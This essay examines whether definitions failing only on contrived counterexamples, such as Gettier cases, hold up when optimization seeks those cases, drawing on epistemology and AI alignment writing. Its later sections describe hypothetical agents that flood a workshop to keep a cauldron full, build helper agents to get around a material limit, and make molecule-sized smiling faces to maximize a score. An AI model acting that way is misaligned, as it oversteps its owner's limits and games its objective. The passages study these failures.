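# Are definitions that fail only on contrived cases good enough when optimization seeks out such cases?

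## What a definition is for, and what a counterexample shows

A counterexample to a definition is a case on which the definition gives the wrong verdict. Philosophers test definitions by looking for such cases, often strange ones, such as a dog disguised as a sheep or a county full of fake barns. Whether a strange case is reason enough to reject a definition has become a practical question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because its researchers want definitions of concepts like agency and deception that they can build into training and tests. Many philosophers hold that a definition can be acceptable despite a few odd failures, but many alignment researchers reply that a strong optimizer (any process that searches hard for whatever scores highest on a measure) will find exactly those failures.

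### The job and the ten coins

The best-known counterexample in modern philosophy comes from Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). It challenges the definition that a person knows a proposition if and only if the proposition is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a man who confidently believes, on no particular basis, that a tossed coin will land tails. If it does land tails, his belief was true, but he did not know that it would.

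In Gettier's story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. So Smith believes that Jones will get the job and that he has ten coins in his pocket. From this Smith deduces the slightly weaker claim that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it.

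The weaker belief is true, because Smith is the man who will get the job and he has the ten coins. Smith also believes it. The third condition, justification, depends on two assumptions that Gettier states beforehand. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is when he takes the president's word about Jones. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, deduces another from it, and accepts the second because of that deduction, then he is justified in believing the second too. A reader who rejects either assumption can reject the conclusion, but if both hold, Smith has a justified true belief.

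Yet he does not seem to know. His belief is true because of the number of coins in his own pocket, and he has no idea how many there are. All his evidence is about Jones, who is not getting the job. The justification condition was supposed to rule out beliefs that are true by luck, but his belief is true by luck even though his evidence is good.

### Two ways to be wrong

The three-part definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked claims that each of its conditions is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. A necessary condition for something is one it cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is enough to guarantee it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, water and oxygen are necessary for human life but do not guarantee that any humans exist. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient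 for being a Cockney, at least on the traditional definition, which makes the same stronger kind of claim as the definition of knowledge.

A definition can therefore fail in two ways. It can include a case it should leave out, which is a false positive, or leave out a case it should include, which is a false negative. Smith is a false positive because he meets every condition but lacks knowledge. The philosopher Colin Radford proposed a false negative in 1966. In a history quiz, Albert answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he also gets most of the other answers right, which suggests that he once learned the dates and never forgot them. If Albert knows the date without believing it, then belief is not necessary for knowledge. Some philosophers have objected that Albert tacitly believes the date, and others that he doesn't know it.

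That dispute shows that a counterexample consists of a case and a verdict about it, and succeeds only if the verdict is right. Philosophers overwhelmingly accept Gettier's verdict. In *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, Hetherington quotes David Lewis as saying that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, though "Gödel and Gettier may have done it". Hetherington himself doubts that his colleagues understand why the verdict is right, even if it is.

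People outside philosophy mostly go along with the verdict, but how firmly depends on the question. Machery, Stich and colleagues, in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, used a more ordinary story with the same structure. Paul's wife is late home, so he phones a hospital and learns that a woman of her name is there after a car crash. The patient is somebody else, but his wife really is in hospital, a different one, with a heart attack. The researchers kept the answers of 2,230 people at 24 sites. When the choice was between "he knew" and "he thought he knew but did not actually know", clear majorities at 23 sites denied that Paul knew his wife was in hospital, usually between 70 and 90 percent. A plain yes-or-no question gave a much more mixed picture, and at five sites, among them France and Italy, most people said he did know. (One possible reason, which the researchers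 had anticipated, is that people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain".)

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tried three other stories in which someone happens to pick out the one genuine object among many look-alikes. Their 4,724 participants, from 19 regions, were 1.86 times more likely to credit a character with knowledge in the ordinary version of a story than in the lucky version, and the gap varied from story to story. Neither team tested the coin story. Together, the studies support Gettier's verdict as a common reaction, but the results vary enough that it is not absurd to keep the definition and doubt the reaction.

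An edge case is far from the ordinary cases that people made the definition for. It is contrived if someone built it to break the definition, as Gettier built his. The hospital story also shows that an edge case need not be contrived. Having two women with the same name on the same evening is unusual, but it could happen on any night in a large city.

### One failure is enough, or is it?

One case matters so much because philosophers wanted an account of knowledge that holds in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* lays out the argument in symbols. According to the definition, necessarily, a person has knowledge exactly when that person has a justified true belief. A single possible case of justified true belief without knowledge contradicts this, even if no one like Smith has ever existed.

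Even the step from Gettier's story to his conclusion needs some care, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out in 2007. The story leaves many details open, and a reader can fill them in so that it is no longer a counterexample. For example, Smith might have separate, excellent evidence that whoever gets the job will have ten coins on him, in which case he does know it. Philosophers still argue about how best to state the step. But the refutation requires only one possible case, and the usual reading, on which Smith has no such extra evidence, is plainly possible.

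The worst-case standard is to reject a definition if any possible case breaks it, however improbable. People apply this standard when a single failure would be serious. A parent inspecting a balcony railing wants to know whether a toddler could get through any gap, not how wide the average gap is. The alternative, the average-case standard, is to judge a definition by how often it fails on cases drawn from a stated distribution. A commuter judges a bus timetable this way, by how often the bus is late on the days she travels.

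Let D(x) be the classification of a case x under the definition, and let T(x) be the correct classification. The worst-case standard requires D(x) = T(x) for every possible x. The average-case standard requires only that the probability that D(x) ≠ T(x) be below some small number when x is drawn from the stated distribution.

By the second standard, justified true belief does rather well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* grants that few of anyone's actual justified true beliefs are Gettier cases, and raises the possibility that the definition is almost correct as it stands. According to the article, most philosophers were not content with that because someone who cannot explain what makes a case a Gettier case also cannot explain what makes other cases ordinary, and so does not fully understand even the cases the definition gets right. This is a good argument if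 the aim is to understand knowledge, but less obviously so if the aim is more modest, such as counting how many pupils know their times tables.

### A million cases

Suppose a definition fails on one in a million cases from the base distribution, meaning the distribution of cases before anything selects among them. Someone who applied the definition to a hundred cases a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for the first failure. Most people would consider this an excellent definition.

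Suppose instead that a million cases are drawn independently. The chance that at least one is a failure is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With five million cases, it is over 99 percent.

A failure among the cases does no harm unless it is selected, so the selection method matters. If the choice is random, the chance of selecting a failure is still one in a million. But if the search keeps the highest-scoring case, and any failure outscores every genuine case, the chance rises to 63 percent, even though the definition and its error rate on ordinary cases haven't changed.

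The result depends heavily on the second supposition. If failures score no higher than genuine cases, picking the top score does not favor them, and the risk stays at one in a million. Much of the argument in alignment is about which situation is usual. Pessimists use the term "edge instantiation" for the tendency of top-scoring solutions to lie at strange extremes. A simple pass-or-fail test can also be unreliable when genuine cases are rare. If one case in 100,000 is genuine, a million cases contain about ten genuine cases and, on average, one false case that passes. About one in eleven of the cases that pass is then false.

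A tourist who knows nothing about a town picks the restaurant with a queue outside. The queue is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, in this case good food. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for cases that score high on a measure or pass a test. Picking the longest queue out of three restaurants is weak pressure and probably sensible, but picking the longest out of three thousand is strong pressure and may well lead to a restaurant whose queue is long because the kitchen is slow. An adversary is someone or something that selects for a definition's failures on purpose, like an owner who pays people to stand in line.

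Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people select for the proxy itself. If a popular guidebook ranked restaurants by queue length, owners would have a reason to seat guests slowly, and queue length would soon indicate very little about the food. Even if everyone were honest, the guidebook could get a poor list just by printing the longest queues it found.

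Rarity hardly hinders an adversary, who can construct a counterexample from the definition instead of waiting for one to occur. Gettier looked at the three conditions, saw how a belief could meet them without being knowledge, and wrote down a case. A low failure rate on the base distribution does not protect against someone who works this way. The average-case standard can still apply, but it has to use the distribution that the adversary or the search produces, and usually nobody has measured that one.

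### Thinking, measuring, selecting

How much a contrived counterexample matters depends on what the definition is for. This report is organized around three uses: reasoning with a definition, measuring existing things with it, and using it as a target, filter or rule that things are chosen to satisfy. This division is not standard in the literature.

The rough definition that a tomato is ripe when it is red has false negatives, since some varieties are still green when ripe, and false positives, since a red tomato can have little taste. A gardener reasons with this definition when she works out that her plants need another two weeks of sun. Green-ripening varieties don't affect her reasoning unless she is growing one.

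A farmer who defines a ripe tomato as a red one *measures* with that definition when he photographs a field and counts the red fruit to estimate how much of the crop is ready. If one red tomato in fifty is not ripe, his estimate is about 2 percent too high, and he can correct for this by tasting a sample. Counting does not change the tomatoes, so the error stays the same.

A supermarket *selects* with the definition when it buys only red fruit. Growers then profit from red tomatoes, ripe or not. They can pick the fruit green, which makes it easier to ship, and turn it red with ethylene gas. A plant breeder who saves seed from the reddest plants every year may drift toward bright, dull-tasting fruit without meaning to deceive anyone. After some years, the supermarket's shelves may hold far more false positives than the farmer found in his field.

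Only selecting creates pressure toward the failures by itself, but measuring and thinking can turn into selecting. If the farmer's bank lends to him according to his count of red fruit, his measurement has become a target. The same can happen to thinking when somebody turns the conclusion into a purchasing rule. Philosophers who think with a definition of knowledge also face pressure toward its failures, but that pressure comes from critics who look for counterexamples. Believing that knowledge is justified true belief does not put more people in Smith's position.

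Selection increases false positives when a rule rewards whatever fits the definition, as the supermarket's does, and false negatives when a rule forbids whatever fits. A buyer who rejects moldy fruit, and defines moldy as having visible spots, will end up with fruit that is moldy on the inside. When someone uses a definition of deception to screen AI systems, the rule forbids what fits, so the cases to worry about are the deceptions that the definition leaves out.

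One position is to keep a good definition despite rare counterexamples, as the philosopher Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 for the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, instead wants what he calls true names, mathematical formulations that keep working as intended under heavy optimization pressure. Others accept that definitions will stay imperfect and propose limiting how hard anything optimizes against them. A fourth position is that a well-built system would not search for edge cases in its own standards.

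## The case for keeping a definition despite rare counterexamples

Moral philosophers and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat counterexamples differently. Utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is whichever does the most good overall, implies that punishing an innocent person is sometimes right. Nearly everyone finds that wrong, but few philosophers think it immediately refutes utilitarianism. Yet Gettier's story about Smith and the ten coins persuaded most epistemologists that knowledge is not justified true belief. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that unless the two cases differ in some important way, one group is making a mistake, and that it is usually the epistemologists.

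### An argument from simplicity

His argument has three premises and a cautious conclusion:

1. Intuitions about cases are sometimes wrong, even when almost everybody shares them.
2. The correct theory of a concept is the one that does best overall at matching people's intuitions while staying simple and systematic.
3. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief matches a great many intuitions, and it may be enough simpler and more systematic than its rivals to make up for the ones it violates.

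So knowledge may be justified true belief after all, and the intuition that Smith does not know may be an error.

Weatherson uses "intuition" to mean the way something seems to a person, which can differ from what the person believes. Intuitions can be wrong, as when slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. Two other examples are closer to Gettier's. Gilbert Ryle had the intuition that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's work on conversation offers an explanation. Calling an action voluntary sounds odd unless there is some reason to raise the question, and people mistake the oddness for falsehood. People who said that whales were fish were also wrong, because living in water turned out not to be the most important thing that most fish have in common. In both examples, people gave up an intuition to get a better way of grouping things.

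The second premise expands into four tests. A theory should agree with intuitions, especially strong ones, unless there is a good explanation of why they mislead. It should not have unacceptable consequences elsewhere. It should explain a significant concept in terms of other significant concepts, and it should be simple. No single test is decisive. For example, the theory that a person knows every truth so long as she exists is very simple, but it conflicts with so many intuitions that nobody should accept it.

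Weatherson argues that someone who says Smith knows need not be changing the meaning of "know". He draws on David Lewis's theory that a word refers to whichever property best combines agreement with how people use the word and naturalness, which means roughly that the things with the property really belong together. Natural properties are scarce, so the one a word refers to may not fully match how people use it. Weatherson takes the long failure to find a definition that fits every intuition about knowledge as evidence that "know" is such a word. If so, everyone can misapply it a little, as people once did when they called whales fish.

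He thinks it is possible, "although perhaps not likely", that the definition is correct, and he ends with an objection he finds quite compelling. Peter Klein suggested to him that some justified true beliefs are in some sense justified because they are true, while in others the truth and the justification coincide by luck. If these two kinds have little to do with each other, justified true belief is not a natural property, and the definition loses the advantage that was supposed to outweigh the Gettier cases.

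Weatherson's argument would be much the same if Gettier cases were common. He mentions that many people discount a counterexample for being obscure or fantastic, but he grants that Gettier found a large class of cases that go against the definition. He also isn't asking anyone to accept errors. If he is right, Smith knows who will get the job, at least under the description "the man with ten coins in his pocket", so the definition classifies Smith's case correctly.

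A weaker claim is that the definition is wrong about Smith but that this hardly matters. McGinn defends a version of this claim in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?* He accepts that Gettier's cases are not knowledge, but he thinks a theory can be good without covering every conceivable case. If a chemist says that water consists of H2O, a philosopher might object that hydrogen and oxygen could exist in the right proportions but be so spread out that nobody would call the result water. McGinn argues that the chemist can ignore this objection because she was describing actual water, not every possible use of the word. Likewise, he thinks the old definition picks out the main elements of knowledge and covers the central cases.

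The two defenses have very different consequences for anyone who uses the definition for selection. Suppose a search finds a thousand people in Smith's position. If Weatherson's defense succeeds, they all have knowledge. On McGinn's view they are false positives, and his assurance that such cases are uncommon no longer helps.

Weatherson's defense has a limit too, since it concerns what a word means, and a case can count as knowledge and still be unsafe. Suppose a nurse looks up a dose on the wrong patient's chart, and the right patient happens to need the same dose. If knowledge is justified true belief, she knows the dose. Her hospital would still want to prevent this, because next time the two charts may differ.

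### More noise, simpler curves

Statistics offers another reason not to change a theory for every awkward case. Suppose a student hangs weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilograms from a spring that stretches exactly one centimeter per kilogram. She misreads the ruler once and writes down stretches of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 centimeters. If she insists on a formula that fits every reading, she can have one:

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4

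Here x is the weight in kilograms and y is the stretch in centimeters. The fraction equals 1 at 3 kilograms and zero at the other four weights, so the curve passes through all five points. But it predicts a stretch of 16 centimeters at 6 kilograms and 52 centimeters at 7 kilograms.

The straight line that best fits the same readings by least squares is y = x + 0.2. It misses every reading, by 0.2 centimeters at four weights and by 0.8 at 3 kilograms. Yet it predicts 6.2 and 7.2 centimeters for 6 and 7 kilograms, which is nearly right, and she can tell from the large miss at 3 kilograms which reading to check.

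Now she hangs 6 kilograms and correctly reads 6 centimeters. Her formula misses this new point, so she needs a longer one. The lowest-degree polynomial through all six points predicts a stretch of −8 centimeters at 7 kilograms, which would mean that the spring gets shorter. Her previous formula predicted 52. The prediction changes this much because she insists on fitting every point exactly, including one bad reading. The straight line, fitted again, predicts about 7.1.

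Williamson (2023) argues in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that philosophers have for decades been doing something like what statisticians call overfitting. Verdicts on thought experiments are like measurements, and philosophers complicate a definition until it agrees with all of them. They add a condition to exclude a false positive, or an alternative to admit a false negative. Each change tends to cause problems elsewhere, and the definitions get longer without converging. He compares this to the way astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition added epicycles, circles upon circles, whenever a planet was not where they had predicted.

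The comparison works only if some verdicts are wrong, which is likely even if each verdict is fairly reliable. If each of fifty verdicts has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is about 8 percent. Philosophers can also agree on a wrong verdict, because people share mental shortcuts. Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* gives the example of ignoring small differences. This usually works well, but it also leads people to accept that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and therefore that a single grain is a heap. Thinking harder about each grain won't fix the error if the shortcut itself is at fault.

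Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* applies the point to Gettier cases with the slogan "more noise means simpler curves". He co-authored a 2001 study suggesting that verdicts on these cases varied between cultures. He now reports that attempts to replicate it found the opposite, a fairly stable tendency to deny knowledge. But he lists other signs of noise. People are more willing to say that someone knows if the outcome is morally bad. They are less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they have just read a story about a justified false belief. If an object is secretly replaced, they credit its owner with knowledge more readily when the replacement is nearly identical. In one experiment, people read that a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty. When the detective was right only by luck, nearly half of them later misremembered the word as "knew".

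He concludes only that justified true belief is a live possibility and that nobody can yet tell whether its simplicity makes up for its poor fit. Scientists have formulas for that kind of trade-off, such as the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data when those parameters have their best values. The lowest score is best, so an extra parameter helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the 2 points it adds. Philosophers don't know how to count the parameters of a definition of knowledge or measure how far each definition is from the data. Without such a measure, a preference for simplicity could also go too far, since "knowledge is true belief" is simpler still.

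The evidence of noise also supports the old definition less than it may seem to. A thermometer that wavers between −2 and −8 degrees is imprecise, but it is still good evidence of frost. Similarly, the verdict that Gettier cases aren't knowledge mostly varies in strength without reversing. Weinberg himself says that a majority for knowledge is extraordinarily rare in the standard types of case, although Machery and colleagues later found a few such majorities with their yes-or-no question. Keeping the definition requires evidence that people's verdicts err in a particular direction, which variation in strength doesn't show.

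Williamson asks anyone who defends the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to say which mental shortcut misleads people about Gettier cases, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it leads them to judge that the subjects lack knowledge. They should also explain why "know" refers to justified true belief and not to something closer to what the shortcut tracks. He knows of no promising attempt at any of this.

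Williamson thinks the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief was itself an early case of overfitting, because it joins conditions that have little to do with each other. People readily say that a dog knows where its owner is, but it seems out of place to ask whether the dog is justified. He also cites simple formal models in which the statements a person "knows" on the old definition are exactly those that can be made by joining a truth and a justified belief with "or", which is an odd collection for an ordinary word to pick out. For example, suppose Ann has good evidence that the bakery is open, although it is closed, and a fox she has never seen is asleep in her garden. The statement "the bakery is open or there is a fox in the garden" is true because of the fox, and Ann is justified in believing it because of her evidence about the bakery. The models assume that someone justified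 in believing one statement is justified in believing any "or" statement that contains it, which Williamson grants may be unrealistic.

The overfitting argument is a good reason not to patch a definition after every counterexample, but it only weakly supports keeping this particular definition. Williamson himself guesses that overfitting never made philosophers miss a correct analysis of words like "know" and "cause", because no such analysis exists.

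### Definitions made for a purpose

The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap used a method he called explication, which avoids much of this dispute. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The replacement should be similar enough to the original to take its place, exact, fruitful (it should allow useful general laws) and as simple as the other three requirements permit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he did not present this list as complete, and he thought a concept needs explication only if it is not clear enough for the purpose in question.

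A voting age of 18, for example, replaces the vague idea of being mature enough to vote. Sensible seventeen-year-olds and foolish forty-year-olds don't refute the law, because officials need a test they can apply to millions of people without argument. An exact age provides that test, and this benefit justifies misclassifying many teenagers.

Some AI alignment researchers describe part of their work, which they call deconfusion, in similar terms. On one account, deconfusion replaces a muddled idea with better-understood ones, always with an application in mind. The application, which may be mere curiosity, determines what counts as success. The new version of the idea should help with that application, whether or not it captures the idea's essence. A list of examples is enough for some applications, while others need a formal definition. Weinberg sees a similar possibility in explication,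 where philosophers could keep several versions of "knowledge" for different purposes and stop looking for the one correct version.

McGinn thinks the insights in the old definition of knowledge are "adequate for most practical purposes", and this seems right. Teachers, judges and newspaper editors have good reason to distinguish what someone knows from what they merely believe, and they can usually do so by asking whether the belief is true and supported by evidence.

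However, judging a definition by its purpose does not always excuse rare counterexamples. A museum that counts visitors by turns of the turnstile can ignore the children who spin it for fun, because it is only measuring attendance. A subway system that uses the same test to select whom to admit has to care about people who squeeze through in pairs, even if few did so when the turnstiles were installed. Carnap's method can deal with both cases, but only if whoever states the purpose also considers how people will respond to the definition. The phrase "most practical purposes" does not specify whether uses like the subway's are included.

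### What a rare case can reveal

In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Turri tests Weatherson's defense by its own standards. He considers a rival definition, on which knowledge is justified true belief that is also undefeated, meaning roughly that no further fact would destroy the person's justification if she learned it. Smith's belief is defeated because he would lose his justification if he learned that he was getting the job himself. The rival definition matches intuition on the standard Gettier cases. It is a little less simple than the old one, but Turri argues that it must be more systematic, because it keeps all the old definition's connections between knowledge and other concepts and adds a connection to defeat.

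This reply is too quick, because if every added condition made a definition more systematic, the long definitions that Williamson complains about would be the most systematic of all. But it does show that Weatherson's scale settles little as it stands, since the scale doesn't specify how much simplicity to give up for a new connection. Weinberg has a similar worry about naturalness. He doubts that anyone could find out whether justified true belief is a more natural property than true belief produced by a reliable process.

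Turri also offers an example that gives the old definition some support. Bad Henry, a vandal with a bazooka, destroys what he takes to be a barn. It is the only real barn in a county full of fakes. Many people would say that Henry knew, as he fired, that he was destroying a barn, in which case he also knew that it was a barn. An innocent tourist who looked at the same barn from the same spot had the same evidence, so he must have known too. Critics can answer that people say "knew" here to blame Henry, and the experiments on morally bad outcomes fit that answer. Turri thinks that the example should still make philosophers less confident in their verdict that the tourist doesn't know.

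Turri ultimately rejects the old definition because he thinks knowledge also requires the true belief to manifest the person's intellectual powers. Suppose a microwave oven heats a cup of water in the usual way until the water boils. In a second case, the waves set fire to a badly insulated wire, the fire disables the oven, and the flames boil the water. The oven's power to heat plays a part both times, but the oven boils the water only in the first case, so only that boiling manifests its power. Similarly, Smith reasons well about Jones, but his conclusion is true because of coins he never counted, so his true belief doesn't manifest his intellectual powers.

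Turri's definition is more damaging to the old one than another long list of conditions would be, because it adds only one relation, manifestation, which also applies to breaking glasses and boiling water, and it predicts where the old definition will fail. On Weatherson's scale it looks like a strong competitor. But Turri never defines manifestation. He relies on people to recognize it, which may be fine for thinking about knowledge but would be little help to an engineer who had to write a test for it.

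Turri's proposal also challenges McGinn's claim that the old definition gets the main elements right. If knowledge depends on how ability and truth are connected, then that connection is a main element too, and the old definition omits it. Because the connection is present in every ordinary case, nobody noticed the omission until they considered a strange case in which it was missing.

### How rare are they?

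Programmers seem to run into such cases fairly often. Somers (2019), in *The three-page paper that shook philosophy*, recalls that he and his colleagues at the company Genius used "gettier" as a common noun. He once changed how the search box on a web page behaved when a user pressed Enter. After he released the change, the cursor no longer appeared in the box when the page loaded. He concluded that his release had caused the problem, and he had good evidence because he had just edited closely related code. He was right, but the fault was in a colleague's change to the underlying framework, which he had merged into his own work and released with it.

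In Somers's other example, users stopped receiving email notifications, and he found a recent code change that seemed to explain it. In fact the email service had gone down at almost the same moment. This example fits Gettier's pattern less well, because if the outage was the real cause, the belief that the code change was responsible may have been false. Somers concedes that a philosopher might not count his examples, and that "True gettiers are rare". Still, the search box example fits the pattern well, and programmers could plausibly meet such cases because many changes go out together and the one that looks responsible is not always the cause.

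Nobody seems to have measured how common Gettier cases are in everyday life. Weinberg calls them "both rare and weird", but he relies on his readers' own experience and says that the claim needs testing. His claim is about how often people evaluate such a case and recognize its structure, which may be far less often than the cases occur. Someone who believes the right thing for the wrong reason usually has no occasion to find out. If one justified true belief in ten thousand were a Gettier case, and a person formed a thousand such beliefs a day, she would have one about every ten days and might notice one in a decade. Somers says that he and his colleagues started seeing Gettier cases everywhere once they had a word for them.

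The old definition of knowledge may therefore work very well for beliefs about the weather and noticeably worse for beliefs about last night's software release. The practical and statistical defenses both assume that a definition will be applied to cases like those it already fits. The Akaike criterion, for example, estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source as the old. The student's straight line works at 7 kilograms because the spring behaves there as it did at 5. At 60 kilograms the wire may stretch permanently, which she could not have predicted from her readings. This may never matter if she weighs ordinary bags of flour, but if her task is to get the longest stretch she can, she will keep adding weight and may reach the range where the line fails.

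## The case for definitions that survive optimization

Many alignment researchers expect powerful AI systems to act like the student who keeps adding weight to her spring. If people give such a system a score to maximize, it will search among extreme cases that nobody considered when writing the score. Any definition used in the score then has to be right far outside the range where anyone has checked it.

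### Filling a cauldron

Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* illustrates the problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, intending it to pour in about four buckets of water and stop. Instead, the agent floods the workshop. In the simplest version, its score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

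The owner might forbid the agent from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent then uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which the rule doesn't cover, and they flood the workshop.

A more promising patch is to give the agent a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing. But the agent can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, since the agent might malfunction or somebody might take water out. It therefore maximizes its expected score, which equals the probability that the cauldron holds at least four buckets. Suppose that pouring in four buckets and shutting down gives a probability of 99.9 percent, while building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron gives 99.99 percent. The difference is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for a wet floor or for extreme measures, so the agent builds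 the helpers.

The owner could also tell the agent to accept any plan that scores at least 0.999. Both plans pass, so the result depends on how the agent generates plans. If one step of that process ranks plans by something else, such as how little disk space they use, and the flooding plan ranks higher, the workshop floods again.

The cauldron in the flooded workshop really is full, so the story is not a counterexample to the definition "a cauldron is full if it holds at least four buckets of water." The flood is a false positive only if the definition is meant to capture what the owner wanted, which was a full cauldron and a dry floor. So even a perfect definition of a word can fail as a target for optimization.

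Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a more general observation, that maximizing one quantity tends to push the quantities left out of the score to extremes. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, and having them learn that goal from pictures of smiling people. Suppose a system's score is the number of things it makes that look like smiling faces, and it has a fixed amount of material. If it uses a tenth as much material for each face, it can make ten times as many. It therefore scores highest by making the smallest faces that still count, perhaps the size of molecules, which have little to do with happy people.

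The argument depends on the assumptions that an agent doesn't care what its owner meant unless somebody builds it to care, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. It also depends on how many options the agent has. A robot that could only carry buckets would do no great harm under the four-bucket rule, though it might stand by the cauldron to top it up. The rule would look sound in tests with that robot and fail only with a later robot that could build helpers. Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis about advanced agents. He thinks most simple patches will fail, but not that the problem is unsolvable.

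### No enemy needed

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about computer security, where attackers try to outwit the designer, as the agent in the cauldron story does not. A security expert in the dialogue imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. Of the 2^8,000 possible inputs (roughly 10^2,400), 10^100 make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take about 10^2,291 seconds on average to find the first failure, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Yet an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out one of the bad inputs.

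The expert says optimization is what makes security hard, because anything that systematically selects for particular outcomes can push a program into states its designer never imagined. She calls her listener's explanation, that the programmer faces a clever opponent, almost right, but the optimization doesn't have to be clever. Bacteria, for example, don't plan to defeat a doctor, but if an antibiotic kills all except one in a billion, the survivors are the ones that multiply.

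The dialogue also contrasts two ways of responding to a weakness. Suppose a programmer worries that an attacker will read the file where a computer stores its users' passwords. She can encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide the second key somewhere else. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each of seven keys, his chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But the chances aren't independent, because a bug that lets him read the disk directly may expose every key at once. Each new hiding place also adds code that might contain such a bug.

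The better solution is to store only a scrambled version of each password, produced by a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what she typed and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file still has no password to type in, unless one is weak enough to guess. The programmer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the file. People who patch a definition after every counterexample are in much the same position as the programmer with seven keys, and the alternative is to find a definition that doesn't rely on the next failure staying undiscovered.

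### Correlation and the radio leak

Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that some definitions survive optimization. He starts with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth rejects the lesson many people draw from this, that every measure fails once somebody optimizes for it.

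His example is a piece of secure electronic equipment that gives off faint radio signals. The engineers want to keep an adversary from learning anything about the signals inside the equipment, so they make sure the radio leak has zero correlation with those signals. An adversary still extracts information from the leak with more complicated statistics. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so uncorrelated quantities can still be related in other ways.

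Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability one third, and the leaked signal is Y = X². Then X averages 0, Y averages 2/3, and XY, which equals X³, averages 0. The covariance of X and Y, on which their correlation depends, is:

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

So the correlation is zero. But X is 0 exactly when Y is 0, so an adversary who receives Y learns whether X is 0. This raises the chance that his best guess about X is right from one in three to two in three.

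Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Three equally likely values of X amount to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. Two thirds of the time, the adversary receives Y = 1, which leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit. The rest of the time he receives Y = 0, which leaves no uncertainty. On average 0.667 bits remain, so the mutual information is:

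I(X;Y) = 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.918 bits

If the engineers instead achieve zero mutual information, every value of X is exactly as likely after the adversary receives Y as before. Nothing he calculates from Y can help him, no matter how clever he is or how long he works. Wentworth calls a formulation with this kind of robustness a true name.

Testing for zero correlation is reasonable when the two signals jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a common assumption in engineering, because zero correlation then guarantees zero mutual information. An engineer who had only worked with such signals would never see the test fail. But it can fail on other kinds of signals, and an adversary would look for those.

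Engineers can still make mistakes when they require zero mutual information, as a reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out. Suppose the secret key is a random bit K, the radio leak is an independent random bit R, and the device uses slightly more electricity when R and K differ. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about K by itself, but someone who measures both can work out K. The engineers should have required zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. With this kind of definition, they don't have to anticipate what he might calculate, but they still have to know what he can observe.

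Wentworth wants formulations this solid for the concepts that alignment plans depend on. One is human values, or at least something that reliably points to them, because an AI system that learns from people's ratings will learn to produce whatever looks good to the raters. Others are optimization and goals. With true names for these, researchers could inspect a trained system to see whether it was pursuing a goal nobody intended.

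He also considers the objection that people now make good nails without a mathematical definition of a good nail. Competition and reputation solved that problem long before anyone had a theory of markets. Wentworth grants that alignment researchers could stumble on a solution in the same way. But without a true name they wouldn't know which parts of it mattered, and the failures he worries about look fine at first. A carpenter, by contrast, finds out that a nail is bad when he tries to hammer it in, and can buy from someone else the next day.

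### Small errors everywhere

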